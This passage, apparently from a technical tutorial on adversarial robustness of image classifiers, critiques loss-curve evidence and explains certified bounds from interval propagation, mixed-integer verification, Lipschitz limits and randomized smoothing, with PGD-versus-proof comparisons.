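The average loss rose along similar curves in the two adversarially trained networks and ended at 0.388 in one and 0.440 in the other. Durgule contrasts this small difference with the gap of nearly 60 points at a budget of 0.2, and concludes that loss curves don't reliably indicate robustness. But the curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the two networks were almost equally robust, so we would expect similar curves.

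The paper's summary also describes the gradient directions as similar, but its measurements show a large difference early in the attack. The cosine between gradients at successive steps began at 0.76 in the network trained at 0.1 and at 0.20 in the other. The data therefore support only the narrower conclusion that two networks can have nearly the same robust accuracy at a given budget but very different gradient alignment. Steady gradients show that an attack has a consistent direction to follow, but they don't show that the model is robust to it.

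Durgule found that the step at which each image first failed separated the networks best. But this isn't independent evidence of robustness, because the share of images that survive all 20 steps is the robust accuracy from a single run.

### Proving a lower bound

A proof has to cover every point in the norm ball, including those no attack visits. Interval bound propagation does this by tracking the lowest and highest values each number in the network could take. For the toy cat with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, x₁ lies between 0.57 and 0.63 and x₂ between 0.27 and 0.33. The "cat" logit is then at least 1.98, and the "dog" logit is at most 1.95. The "bird" logit stays at 0, so no allowed change alters the label.

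At a budget of 0.05, the same method gives a lowest "cat" logit of 1.90 and a highest "dog" logit of 2.05, so it can't rule out a change of label, even though the classifier is robust up to 0.06. The bounds are too loose because they combine the lowest x₁ for "cat" with the highest x₁ for "dog", and one image can't have both. Here the method proves robustness only up to about 0.033.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, call such a method incomplete, because its failure to find a proof doesn't mean that an adversarial example exists. A complete method always settles the question, given enough time. One approach writes a ReLU network as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the input t to a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output a satisfies

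a ≥ 0, a ≥ t, a ≤ uz, a ≤ t − l(1 − z)

where z is 0 or 1. Setting z to 1 forces a = t, and setting it to 0 forces a = 0, so the conditions describe the unit exactly. A solver then looks for the lowest margin in the norm ball. If that margin is positive, the model is robust at this image, and otherwise the solver has found an input on or across the boundary.

Each undecided unit doubles the number of combinations, so 50 of them give about 10¹⁵. Solvers can discard many combinations, but Mangal and colleagues reported in 2023 that complete methods were hard to scale to modern networks.

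Lee and Chandrakasan compared PGD with proofs on networks whose training had made them easier to verify. Their repaired PGD corrects for saturation and smooths the kinks. The proven figure is exact for the first network and a lower bound for the rest.

| Network and ℓ∞ budget | Proven | PGD | Repaired PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | 52.40% (exact) | 54.96% | 54.09% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 75.81% | 78.96% | 77.35% |
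| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 49.80% | 51.76% | 51.18% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 22.40% | 23.49% | 22.86% |

On the first network, PGD missed adversarial examples for 2.56% of the test images, and the repaired attack still missed them for 1.69%. On the other three networks, part of the remaining gap may come from the proof rather than the attack.

Square Attack narrowed a similar gap for one MNIST model in Croce and Hein's tests. The model has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at a budget of 0.3. The best gradient attack reduced its accuracy to 94.88%, and AutoAttack, mainly through Square Attack, reduced it to 93.96%. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 93.32% and 93.96%.

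Larger networks need incomplete methods or a different kind of guarantee. One deterministic approach limits how fast the logits can change anywhere in the input space. If the margin is a and can't change by more than K per unit of ℓ2 distance, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below a/K can alter the label. Mangal and colleagues consider training with such limits the most promising way to produce models that are accurate, robust and quick to certify.

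Randomized smoothing instead replaces the classifier with a vote over many noisy copies of the input. If the noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ and the winning class receives a share p of the votes, no change to the input with ℓ2 length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the result. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, that distance is 0.58. Unlike the earlier estimate from noise errors, this guarantee doesn't assume a flat boundary, but it applies only to the vote, not to the original network. The evaluator also has to estimate p by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. The sampling takes so much computation that researchers typically certify only 1% of the ImageNet validation images.
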